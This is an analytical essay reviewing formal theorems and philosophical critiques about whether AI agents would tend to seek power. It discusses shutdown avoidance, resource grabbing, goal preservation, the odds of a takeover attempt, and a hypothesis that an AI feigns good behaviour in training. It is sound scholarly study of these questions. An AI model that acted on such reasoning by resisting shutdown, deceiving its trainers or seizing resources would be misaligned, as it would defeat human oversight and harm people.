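An agent in the lower corner of the left-hand room has two paths that matter. It can stay there or go back and forth between the lower and upper corners. An agent in the lower corner of the right-hand room can do the same in its own room, and it can also move to the upper corner and stay there. Swapping the labels of the two lower corners, and those of the two upper corners, turns the left-hand options into two of the three right-hand options. If some pairwise swap of labels turns all the options at one state into options at a second state, the second state's options contain a copy of the first's.

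"Most" here refers to permutations of a reward function, which are the ways of reassigning its numbers among the states. If the eight numbers are all different, there are 40,320 permutations. Going right is better than going left for most reward functions if every reward function has at least as many permutations that strictly favour right as permutations that strictly favour left.

The proof pairs the permutations up. Let $R$ be a reward function under which left beats right, and let $R'$ be the result of exchanging the rewards of the two rooms, state by state. The agent can now collect on the right whatever it could collect on the left before, and the left-hand room now offers at most what the right-hand room used to offer. So

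$$V_{\text{right}}(R') \ge V_{\text{left}}(R) > V_{\text{right}}(R) \ge V_{\text{left}}(R')$$

and right beats left under $R'$. No two reward functions have the same partner, so there can't be more permutations that favour left than permutations that favour right.

The two main results generalise this:

- States with more options have more power. If the options at state $s$ contain a copy of the options at state $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much power as $s'$ under most permutations of any distribution of rewards.
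- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. If the options after action $a$ contain a copy of the options after action $a'$, and the agent can't reach either set of states in any other way, then $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$ under most permutations.

The paths to shutdown and to a corner don't match exactly, so the shutdown case needs a further result. The agent reaches shutdown in one step, but has to pass through an entrance before it can settle in a corner. Turner and colleagues therefore consider an agent so patient that only its average reward over the very long run matters. They prove that, for any given state where such an agent could stay forever, most reward functions lead it to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is one of those states, and the agent can't leave it, so the agent tends to avoid entering it.

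In the two-room example, if rewards are drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, a patient agent does best on the right for about 47% of reward functions, on the left for about 29% and in shutdown for about 24%. The theorem guarantees only that staying on is best for at least as many reward functions as shutdown is. How many more depends on the layout.

More power isn't always better, even in this model. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent choosing between a state from which it can reach all three possible endings and a state from which it can reach only two. The first state has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is the better choice for two thirds of reward functions, because an agent that already knows which ending it wants has no reason to make a detour to keep the others available.

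### Four outcomes against one

The result depends mostly on how many outcomes each choice leaves open, which is easier to see in an example without rooms or discounting. Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among four others. It wants the outcome it ranks highest, and every ranking of the five is equally likely. Each outcome comes first in 24 of the 120 possible rankings. The AI therefore has to stay on to get its best outcome in 96 of the 120 rankings, a probability of 4/5.

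Suppose the AI can also choose which of 16 shelves its switched-off hardware will sit on, so that shutdown is divided into 16 outcomes. There are now 20 outcomes, each equally likely to be the best, and only four require staying on. The probability that the best outcome requires staying on falls to 1/5. The AI has gained no worrying new ability, but the same method of counting now predicts that it will probably shut down.

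If all 16 shelves must have the same utility, shutdown is one outcome again and the figure returns to 4/5. It seems right that no sensible agent cares which shelf it sits on, but that is a premise about what agents are likely to care about, and the count was supposed to work without one.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every permutation equal weight, though some may be more likely than others in practice. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. They also warn that their results cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Most real tasks don't meet those conditions, and trained systems are rarely optimal.

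### Theorems about resources, retargeting and training

Three other papers change what is counted or prove something different.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes its argument without counting goals. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for each region's final state. Resources allow the agent to do more, and it can spend resources from one region in another. Suppose it is indifferent to one region, perhaps the one where humans live. If it can take resources there by a plan that recovers at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually produce the energy used to make them, adding that plan never leaves it worse off. Whenever the extra resources would improve a region it does care about, it should take them. Like Bostrom's AI that calculates digits of pi, the agent will cooperate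 with others only while that serves its goal better than force would.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. But their model makes the assumptions explicit. Regions affect one another only through the resources the agent holds, extra resources never do harm, and each region responds to the agent by fixed rules, so nobody in the model plans to stop the agent.

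*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It considers any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is retargetable if every setting that leads to one kind of outcome can be permuted into a setting that leads to the other kind. If each of those settings has $n$ such permutations, all producing different settings, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the second kind of outcome as to the first.

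Suppose a player in the video game Pac-Man can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, so a player that picks the best outcome survives in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli show that a player can have the same tendency without always picking the best outcome. One example is a learning program that tries out actions and settles on whichever seems to have the highest utility. A program that always chooses death is an exception, because changing the utilities doesn't change its choice.

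Turner and Tadepalli connect this to ability through Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. One early learning program, DQN, can't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards will make it leave. Better programs can explore further, so developers can direct them to more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the same will happen in the real world as training methods improve, and that trained agents will then tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function. This claim is about the settings developers could choose, but developers don't choose at random, and Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

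Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They count only the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best available. Several goals can meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent might have learned the goal of getting the coin or the goal of reaching the end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

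Suppose an agent reaches a state it never met in training, where it can shut down or go on to other unfamiliar states. Training put no limit on how it values these states, so reshuffling their rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well. In this version, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can return to some of the other states repeatedly. Suppose shutdown is worth 10, and the agent's best alternative is to remain in a state worth 1. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the discounted visits to that state add up to 5, so staying on is worth 5 and the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying on is worth 50 and shutdown is worth 1, so the agent stays on. When there are $n$ states that the agent could return to often enough, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ partners that don't. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.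 For $n = 4$, this fraction is the 4/5 from the toy case.

Krakovna and Kramar list what this requires. The agent must have learned a goal, and every goal that fits the training must be equally likely. There must be finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards and a high discount rate. The agent must also be unable to get back from the new state to any state it knew in training. They call for research into how likely these assumptions are to hold. Tarsney similarly objects that the power-seeking theorems in general depend on substantial assumptions about the agent's goals and environment, and he tries to do without them by drawing the agent's utilities at random.

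### Turner on trained systems

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (May 2022), Turner used his theorems to predict that most objectives one could write down would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. He also put the chance that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, though he didn't claim to make the full case for that figure there.

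The same year, Turner published an essay whose title states its thesis, "Reward is not the optimization target". Turner and Tadepalli summarise it in a footnote, saying that developers use rewards to adjust a network during training, which changes how it behaves in new situations but doesn't guarantee that the trained system will try to get reward. They add that they are speaking loosely when they imply that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals.

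The 2019 paper shows which actions would be best for an agent that maximises a given reward function. If training with that reward function produces an agent that wants something else, or nothing in particular, the theorem doesn't predict how the agent will act. To bridge this gap, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that a highly capable trained agent may have goals of its own. Different rewards in training would then probably give it different goals, much as changing what a person finds rewarding would change their priorities. They call this speculation, and their prediction about advanced AI is conditional on it.

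### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports fears of a takeover. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help with many of his own goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for expecting a takeover depends on the third and strongest claim, and he raises three objections to the idea that Turner's theorems establish it.

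He first objects that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would explain why humans couldn't simply stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. Turner and colleagues also suggest that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they offer this as a conjecture. They define power only as being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an AI might seek it in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

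The best reply relies on a different theorem, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which is directly about taking resources. Their agent has a reason to take resources whether or not anyone tries to switch it off. If the agent is indifferent to the region where humans live, it will use the resources there as soon as doing so involves no net loss and helps it elsewhere. They argue that even an agent that cares about the state of that region might interfere with it.

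This fills much of the gap, but it requires stronger assumptions. Thorstad isn't indifferent to the people in the bank, so he doesn't rob it, and he and his opponents disagree partly about whether an AI would be indifferent. The plan also has to gain more than it uses up, which is much less likely if people fight back. The objection therefore succeeds against Turner's theorems alone, and a defender has to add premises about what the AI cares about and how strong it is.

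### Dreamland

Thorstad next changes the two-room example by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states, but it can never leave. Everything it does there is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. By the same reasoning that favoured staying on, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland.

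He presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and treat them as it would treat shutdown, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do. The 16 shelves in the toy case illustrate the same objection, but this version uses the theorem's own definitions.

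A defender should accept that agents wouldn't be fooled, and count something other than states. Turner and Tadepalli already do this in part of their discussion of Montezuma's Revenge. They give a value to each of four kinds of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets) and permute those four values, instead of giving every possible screen its own reward. Two screens that show the same items then have the same reward, however much they differ in other ways, so adding a thousand empty rooms wouldn't make empty rooms any more attractive. If an AI's goal likewise concerned features of the outside world, such as how many factories or forests it contains, Dreamland would offer nothing that shutdown didn't, and enlarging Dreamland would make no difference.

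I think a defender can escape the dilemma this way, but only by first deciding which features of the world an AI's goals are likely to be about. Dreamland would be very attractive to an AI that cared about its own internal states. The theorem can't rule out such goals, and a different list of features can change what most goals favour.

### Actual values and permuted values

Thorstad's last and most general objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever it would do under permuted ones. In the two-room example, an agent that gives shutdown a reward of 3, each left corner 2, each right corner 1 and everything else 0 will shut down. It would prefer to stay on if the rewards for shutdown and one of the corners were swapped, but that doesn't affect what it does with its actual rewards.

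Permutations of an agent's values would be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts that it could, and uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her under a different permutation of his values, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't have that one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of permutations that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one. He thinks an intelligent AI with reasonably good training would be in a similar position. It could see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity even if its moral understanding were far from perfect.

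Turner had answered a version of this last point in his dissertation. His answer, which amounts to the orthogonality thesis, was that an AI may know what people want and still not act on it. This weakens Thorstad's case for optimism about training, but it doesn't show that permutations are a good guide to the values an AI will have.

Krakovna and Kramar come closer to showing that. They permute only the values that training left open. If an AI always helped the many old ladies it met in training, they would rule out any permutation that made it rob one. But its values for situations unlike any in training could still have been different, and for a very powerful AI, the chance to escape human control might be such a situation. Restricting the permutations in this way answers the complaint that the theorems ignore training altogether.

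It doesn't answer the whole objection, because Krakovna and Kramar assume that all the goals that fit the training are equally likely. People who have never had the chance to embezzle from a charity mostly don't have random attitudes to doing so, since they extend what they learned elsewhere. An AI might also extend its values in a regular way to situations it hasn't met, and that regularity could make it more or less willing to accept shutdown. CoinRun shows that a system can extend what it learned in a way its developers didn't intend, but not that all the possible extensions are equally likely.

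Others argue that training would favour power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that an AI with misaligned goals might expect its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and so behave well during training. This would earn it high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals that led it to seek them. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If this account is correct, the goals that favour power deserve extra weight, and the argument no longer depends on all permutations being equally likely. It rests instead on a hypothesis about how training works, which experiments can test, and the theorems add little support.

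## What follows if an AI's goals are drawn at random

Krakovna and Kramar used training to narrow down which goals an AI might have. The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney instead assume that we know nothing about what an AI wants. They treat its goals as a random draw and work out what a rational agent would probably do. This assumption favors the takeover argument because it sets aside one reason to doubt it, which is that training might produce harmless goals. Even so, Gallow finds support for little of Bostrom's list. Tarsney finds support for more of it, mainly for an AI with a good chance of getting nearly all the power there is.

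### A billion dollars

Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference from what would help an agent to what it will pursue. A billion dollars might help Gallow get what he wants, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time it would take and he might fail anyway. Similarly, resources and technology may be useful to nearly any AI that has them, but whether it's rational to pursue them also depends on what trying would take, the chance of failure, what failure would lead to, and what else the AI could do instead.

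Gallow thinks talk of incentives hides the difference. "The AI will have an incentive to gain resources" can mean that resources would help the AI, or that trying to get them is its best option. The first claim is easy to defend, but a prediction of takeover needs the second. Gallow calls the slide between them a motte-and-bailey, in which someone relies on a strong claim but retreats to a weaker one when challenged.

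Some people have answered that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the difference hardly matters. Gallow objects that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the downsides small is already assuming something about its desires. This objection is only partly right. If Gallow could become a billionaire in a morning with no risk of failure, both of his reasons for not trying would disappear. Greater ability reduces the time and risk involved, but not a dislike of the act itself, such as the one that keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank.

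Defining power as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up doesn't show that an AI with randomly drawn goals would seek it either. Power in that sense is useful by definition, but so are birthday candles that can be had without giving anything up, and their usefulness is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to acquire them.

### Sia's desires

Gallow therefore tests the claim about pursuit directly by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia. He represents Sia's desires by a function $D$, which gives every possible world $W$ a number $D(W)$. A world is a complete way history could go, and the number is higher the better that history satisfies Sia. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

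To represent our ignorance, Gallow puts a probability distribution over all such functions and imposes three conditions on it. First, we expect every world to satisfy Sia to the same degree, $\mu$. Second, a world is as likely to exceed $\mu$ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. Third, learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes any others.

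His test for convergence is lenient. When Sia has $n$ acts to choose from, an act passes if Sia chooses it with a probability above $1/n$. With ten acts, 11% is enough.

Gallow also lets Sia care about what it does, not only what results. The description of each world includes the choice Sia made, so two different acts never lead to the same world. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to dismantle humanity, and Gallow doesn't want to rule that preference out in advance.

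Under these conditions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer any act $A$ to any act $B$ as the other way round. This is because every desire function that makes $A$ better has a mirror image about $\mu$, in which a world 3 points above $\mu$ is instead 3 points below. The mirror image is just as likely as the original, and it makes $B$ better. So if Sia has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them would bring it enormous resources.

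With three or more acts to choose from, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. But Gallow proves that Sia chooses each of $n$ acts with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$. For three acts that minimum is 1/4, so no act can have a probability above 1/2.

### The biases Gallow finds

Sia has a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act is certain to lead to one particular world, its expected utility is whatever Sia thinks of that world, which could be very high or very low. If an act could lead to any of ten worlds, its expected utility is an average of ten numbers, and averages tend to stay near the middle. An extreme value is more likely to be the highest of several. When the values of all worlds come from the same bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected utility of an act $A$ has a standard deviation of

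$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of $W$ if Sia does $A$. This comes to $\sigma$ for an act with a certain result and about $0.71\sigma$ for a coin toss between two worlds. If Sia has one act of the certain kind and two coin tosses, it picks the certain act about 36.6% of the time and each coin toss about 31.7% of the time. The certain act passes Gallow's test, but only just.

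Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between prizes $a$ and $b$, and could first change its desires in a way that would make it choose $a$. If it changes them, it ends up in a world where it has new desires and prize $a$. If it keeps them, it can pick whichever it likes better of two worlds, one with each prize. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, the better of those two is also better than the world with new desires two times in three. Gallow expects something similar in many other decisions, and considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

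The remaining bias is towards choices that leave more options for later. For example, in a game with ten prizes, offered one a day, Sia can take the day's prize and end the game or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia waits on the first day with probability 9/10. The bias can be large, and it resembles the count in which four of five outcomes required an AI to stay on.

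But keeping choices open can mean risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the plans open to Sia begin with a round of roulette, because only one begins with the safe option. All else being equal, if Sia settles on a whole plan at the start, it is much more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option.

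Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. Some of these may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't know what it will choose once it is more intelligent, and the survival of a new and disruptive agent may make the future harder to predict than its death would.

He is equally unsure what the biases imply for humans. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded. An AI might also face fewer decisions in that world, since other agents would not be there to force decisions on it. And a bias towards an act doesn't make the act likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that we need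 empirical work on what future AI systems will want.

### Ten spots in a village

The most questionable condition is that we can't infer anything about how Sia values one world from how it values another. If we learned that Sia valued a world with a trillion paperclips highly, we would have no idea how it valued a world with a trillion and one. Hardly any goals in takeover stories are like that. Several readers raised this in comments on a draft of Gallow's paper, and one wrote that we should expect similar worlds to be valued similarly.

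The objection matters because of another exchange on the same draft. A commenter described an agent with a million moves. It can make a small change to the world with each move, or use the first move to improve its technology and the other 999,999 to make larger changes. Gallow's result implies that if we compare any one plan that includes the improvement with any one plan that doesn't, each is equally likely to be the better plan. The commenter accepted this but thought it answered the wrong question, because nearly all of the *best* plans could still begin with the improvement.

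Gallow replied that he didn't know what Sia would do in such a case. If improved technology allowed more choices later, more plans would begin by improving technology, but those plans might also leave more to chance. The commenter then proposed a case without either effect, in which the world is fully predictable and Sia has the same number of options after either first move.

Whether technology still has an advantage then depends on whether similar worlds have similar value. Suppose an AI can walk to any of ten spots in the village where it starts, or build a bicycle and ride to one spot in each of ten different towns. If the values of the 20 spots are drawn independently from the same distribution, each spot is equally likely to be its favourite, so it builds the bicycle half the time. But if it likes all ten spots in the village equally, they count as one option, and it builds the bicycle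 with probability 10/11. The bicycle gives it the same number of places to go, but those places differ more from one another, which is useful only to an agent that values similar places similarly.

So Gallow's failure to find a bias towards technology or resources depends heavily on his independence condition. Real resources plausibly do what the bicycle does. Gallow asked critics of his distribution which one they would use instead. This is a fair request, because an AI might not judge which worlds are similar the way we do. The answer in the 16-shelf example also depended on whether the AI cared which shelf it sat on.

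### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney assumes less about the distribution and doesn't require the utilities to be independent. His random agent maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change an assignment's probability. No range of possible assignments has probability zero. And the agent is practically certain not to value every outcome equally, since an agent that did would in effect have no goals.

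He represents each position an agent could be in as the set of lotteries available there, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He then asks how a random agent chooses between a position with more power and one with less. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the one with less, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the one with more, and absolutely convergent if it chooses that one with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold under every distribution over goals that meets his conditions.

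The answer depends on what makes one range wider than another. Tarsney defines four relations, and outcomes named red, green and blue can illustrate them.

- Inclusion. The stronger position offers every lottery the weaker one offers, and at least one more. An agent that could have red or green for certain in the weaker position might have red, green or blue in the stronger one. If blue is its favourite, it chooses the stronger position. Otherwise it is indifferent and tosses a coin. It therefore chooses more power two times in three. Power in this sense is strictly convergent, though not absolutely.
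- Interiority. The stronger position extends the range in every direction. In the weaker position, the agent can give any colour it likes a 50% chance, with 25% for each of the others. In the stronger one it can give its chosen colour 80%, with 10% for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three colours does better with 80%, so power in this sense is absolutely convergent.
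- Permuted inclusion. The stronger position includes everything the weaker one offers once some outcomes have exchanged places. This guarantees only weak convergence. Suppose one path gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for red, green and blue. The other offers a choice between 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. It has a mirror image of the single lottery and an extra one besides. But an agent that prefers red to green takes the single lottery, and an agent that prefers green takes the other path, so the odds are even. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone that way without it.
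- Permuted interiority. The stronger position includes a rearranged copy of the weaker one, with room to adjust the chances in every direction. Some agents that would otherwise have slightly preferred the weaker position now prefer the stronger one, which tips the balance. Power in this sense is strictly convergent, but an agent that badly wants an outcome more likely in the weaker position will still choose that.

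The objection about similar worlds applies to the permuted versions, because swapping utilities between outcomes treats every pair of outcomes alike. Two nearly identical outcomes are then no more likely to have similar utilities than two very different ones. The results for inclusion and interiority don't depend on being able to swap utilities, so the objection doesn't affect them.

Inclusion and interiority have a different weakness. They apply only when two choices can lead to some of the same lotteries, which never happens in Gallow's model because every world includes a record of what Sia chose. This explains why Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival. Tarsney argues that survival gives an agent more power, because a destroyed agent has just one lottery left, while a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing and has others to choose from. In Gallow's model,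 being dead and sitting still lead to different worlds, and Sia might prefer being dead.

Tarsney's model suits an agent that cares only about results, such as a paperclip maximiser. Gallow's also covers an agent that objects to certain ways of getting results. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power wouldn't seek it, so nothing would be absolutely convergent if we allowed for such aversions. He suggests that strict convergence could still hold, because if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. Attraction and aversion would no longer be equally likely if we knew that developers had succeeded in training the AI to avoid seizing power.

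### What an agent would risk for power

Tarsney's results also bear on Gallow's point about costs. Interiority guarantees that an agent strictly prefers a stronger position, so it will accept some risk to reach one, but how much depends on what it wants. Suppose an agent can try to move from the position with 50% control to the one with 80%, and failure leaves it with the outcome it likes least. If it values red at 1 and the other colours at 0, it will try if the risk of failure is below 37.5%. If it values both red and green at 1, it will try only if the risk is below about 17%, because it was already likely to get something it wanted.

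Real choices seldom fit these relations neatly, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of positions and still be convergent in the way he requires.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Gaining it never requires an agent to give up an outcome it wants, so no position can be worth more to that agent. Because expected utility changes gradually with the available lotteries, near-absolute power is worth almost as much.

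Say that an agent's best outcome has utility 1 and its worst has utility 0, and that absolute power would bring it the best one. If a takeover attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise leads to the worst outcome, its expected utility is $q$. The agent should try if $q$ is greater than $v$, the utility it can expect without trying. We can predict its choice from $q$ and $v$ without knowing which outcomes it wants.

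This allows a rough version of a calculation that Tarsney recommends but leaves to others. Suppose there are a great many outcomes whose utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and that without a takeover the agent can choose among $k$ of them. If a takeover would succeed with probability $q$, the agent attempts it with a probability of about $q^k$, the chance that all $k$ utilities fall below $q$. With a 90% chance of success, the probability of an attempt is 90% if there is one alternative and about 35% if there are ten. Raising the chance of success to 99% brings the ten-alternative figure back to about 90%. So the prediction of a takeover attempt is strongest for an AI that is almost sure to succeed or has very little to lose, and weakest for an agent like the guardian of the button, which does almost as well without a takeover.

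Tarsney similarly argues that we may learn relatively little from the convergence of power in a world with many powerful agents, like ours. Even the strongest agent there can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out things such as a quiet life. We may learn a lot more from it if some AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He adds that the exact probability in a sense doesn't matter, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

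He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he doesn't settle when gaining power means taking it from others.

### Giving up a goal before failing at it

Gallow's result about preserving desires assumes that Sia judges a change by its current desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether rationality gives an agent such a reason to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

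In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She never fails at a goal she has, because no one offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal when she refuses the cake.

The natural objection is that she went wrong on Monday. A critic makes this point in an online discussion of the paper, also titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, using Marian, another of the paper's characters. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she'll lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows she must keep the goal to make that happen. The critic calls this an ordinary failure to take the means to her end. Southan replies that an agent can look ahead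 with its current goal and still treat a future failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal by then.

Another participant says this reply might confuse two ways of scoring the future. An agent can judge every later day by the values it has today, or judge each day by the values it will have on that day. Suppose an AI makes 10 paperclips on the first day. On the second, it can either make 10 more or, if it changes its goal overnight, make 30 cakes. By today's values, keeping the goal is worth 20 and changing it is worth 10. By each day's values, keeping it is worth 20 and changing it is worth 40, so the AI should change. In general, an agent that used the second rule would give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan says his argument doesn't assume either rule. He claims only that changing goals wouldn't be instrumentally irrational, not that AIs will do it.

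Most of this debate uses an expected utility model, which builds in the first rule because a single fixed utility function scores every outcome, including those in which the agent has changed. Within that model, the critic is right about Marian. The timing problem is better understood as a challenge to the idea that every rational agent must fit the model. Southan accepts that AIs will plausibly have self-preserving values, perhaps because humans do and developers don't know how to build very useful systems without them. But this is a prediction about what developers will build, while Bostrom's thesis was meant to cover every possible superintelligence.

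### Extreme resources rather than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) raises a problem with the claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal. Promoting a goal presumably means making it more likely that one will achieve it, so the claim needs a baseline against which to compare that likelihood.

Two obvious ways to define promoting a goal give implausible results. The first is to compare an action with doing nothing. If Artie will get a job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing surely promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. The second is to compare the chances of success before and after the action. Artie has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes now and then, and almost none if he never publishes. He will probably publish regularly, so his overall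 chance starts at about 91%. Publishing now and then would lower it to 75%, so it would seem to work against his goal, even though it is far better than not publishing.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Publishing now and then promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Any conclusion about what an agent has reason to do must include the same comparison. Eating people would serve almost any goal Brett might have better than eating poison would, but this is no reason to fear him unless those are his only choices.

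Sharadin says Bostrom's argument faces the same difficulty. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but an AI will rarely face that choice, and we could keep it from arising by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. An AI with a reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide that reason. Sharadin's example is wanting to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner shop, for which a dollar is as good as a million. He also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. That account helps Bostrom even less, since an extra dollar doesn't make the world any more like one in which you have bought the gum.

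Arbital's test for a convergent strategy already includes the comparison Sharadin asks for, because the strategy has to beat the alternatives. A defender can also argue that a million dollars would make some difference. The shop might be closed, and a millionaire has more ways to get it opened. Like Bostrom's AI checking its 32 paperclips, an expected utility maximiser would accept even a tiny improvement if it could get it without giving anything up. But getting a million dollars takes time, and someone who wants gum right now would have to wait for it. Here Sharadin's argument is much the same as Gallow's.

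Open-ended goals are harder for Sharadin to account for, because an AI calculating digits of pi can always use more computers. He replies that someone would have to show that most goals are open-ended. He adds that even for these goals, seeking extreme resources can be worse than seeking moderate ones, because the attempt is harder and may fail disastrously. This second reply is weak when each additional resource advances the goal by the same amount. A paperclip maximiser, for instance, would attempt a takeover even if it were very unlikely to succeed. For such goals, Sharadin has to rely on the claim that nobody has shown them to be common.

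## Critics who say the unnamed goal still carries assumptions

Sharadin's argument ended with the question of whether most goals are open-ended, which concerns their form. A goal's content is the thing the agent wants, such as paperclips or digits of pi. Its form is how much of that thing the agent wants, where, for how long, and how much of anything else it values it would sacrifice to get it. A writer can leave the content unspecified and still specify the form. Several critics think takeover stories do this, and that "it doesn't matter what the AI wants" therefore holds only for goals with the form those stories assume.

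### Four settings behind the blank

A made-up formula separates the two. Let X be whatever the AI wants, and let its utility be

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\,\sum_{r \in R} \min\{x(r,t),\,c\} \;-\; k\,h$$

where $x(r,t)$ is the amount of X in region $r$ at time $t$, and $h$ is the harm the AI does to people. The remaining letters are settings. $R$ is the set of regions the AI cares about, $T$ is the last moment it cares about, $c$ is the amount of X at which a region has enough, and $k$ is how heavily harm counts.

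For the paperclip maximiser, $R$ is everywhere, $T$ and $c$ are infinite, and $k$ is zero. Replacing paperclips with prime numbers, or with something no human has a word for, doesn't change these settings, so the plot stays the same, but changing a setting can change the plot completely.

Whether an AI has a use for outside resources depends on whether they would help it achieve its goal, even when its subject is abstract. A chess program's goal might be only to give the best reply it can to the position on its screen, using the computer it already has. Resources elsewhere would be of no use to it. The AI that Bostrom imagined working on the Riemann hypothesis has an equally abstract subject, but its goal is to settle the question, and a planet's worth of computers would help.

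### Coffee by nine and a quart of milk

The AI researcher Stuart Russell famously argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, adds that survival helps the robot only for as long as fetching the coffee takes. Suppose its goal is to deliver a cup by nine o'clock. After nine, nothing it does can affect whether the coffee arrived in time, so it no longer has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

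Gallow's quart of milk illustrates a goal that is limited in amount. An AI that wants one quart in the fridge gains nothing from a second, but if it has no deadline, it can still gain a little certainty. If a trip to the shop succeeds 99.5% of the time, seizing the nation's dairies could add at most half a percentage point to the chance of success. If a failed attempt meant no milk at all, the AI, like the guardian of the button, would fight only if it were almost certain to win.

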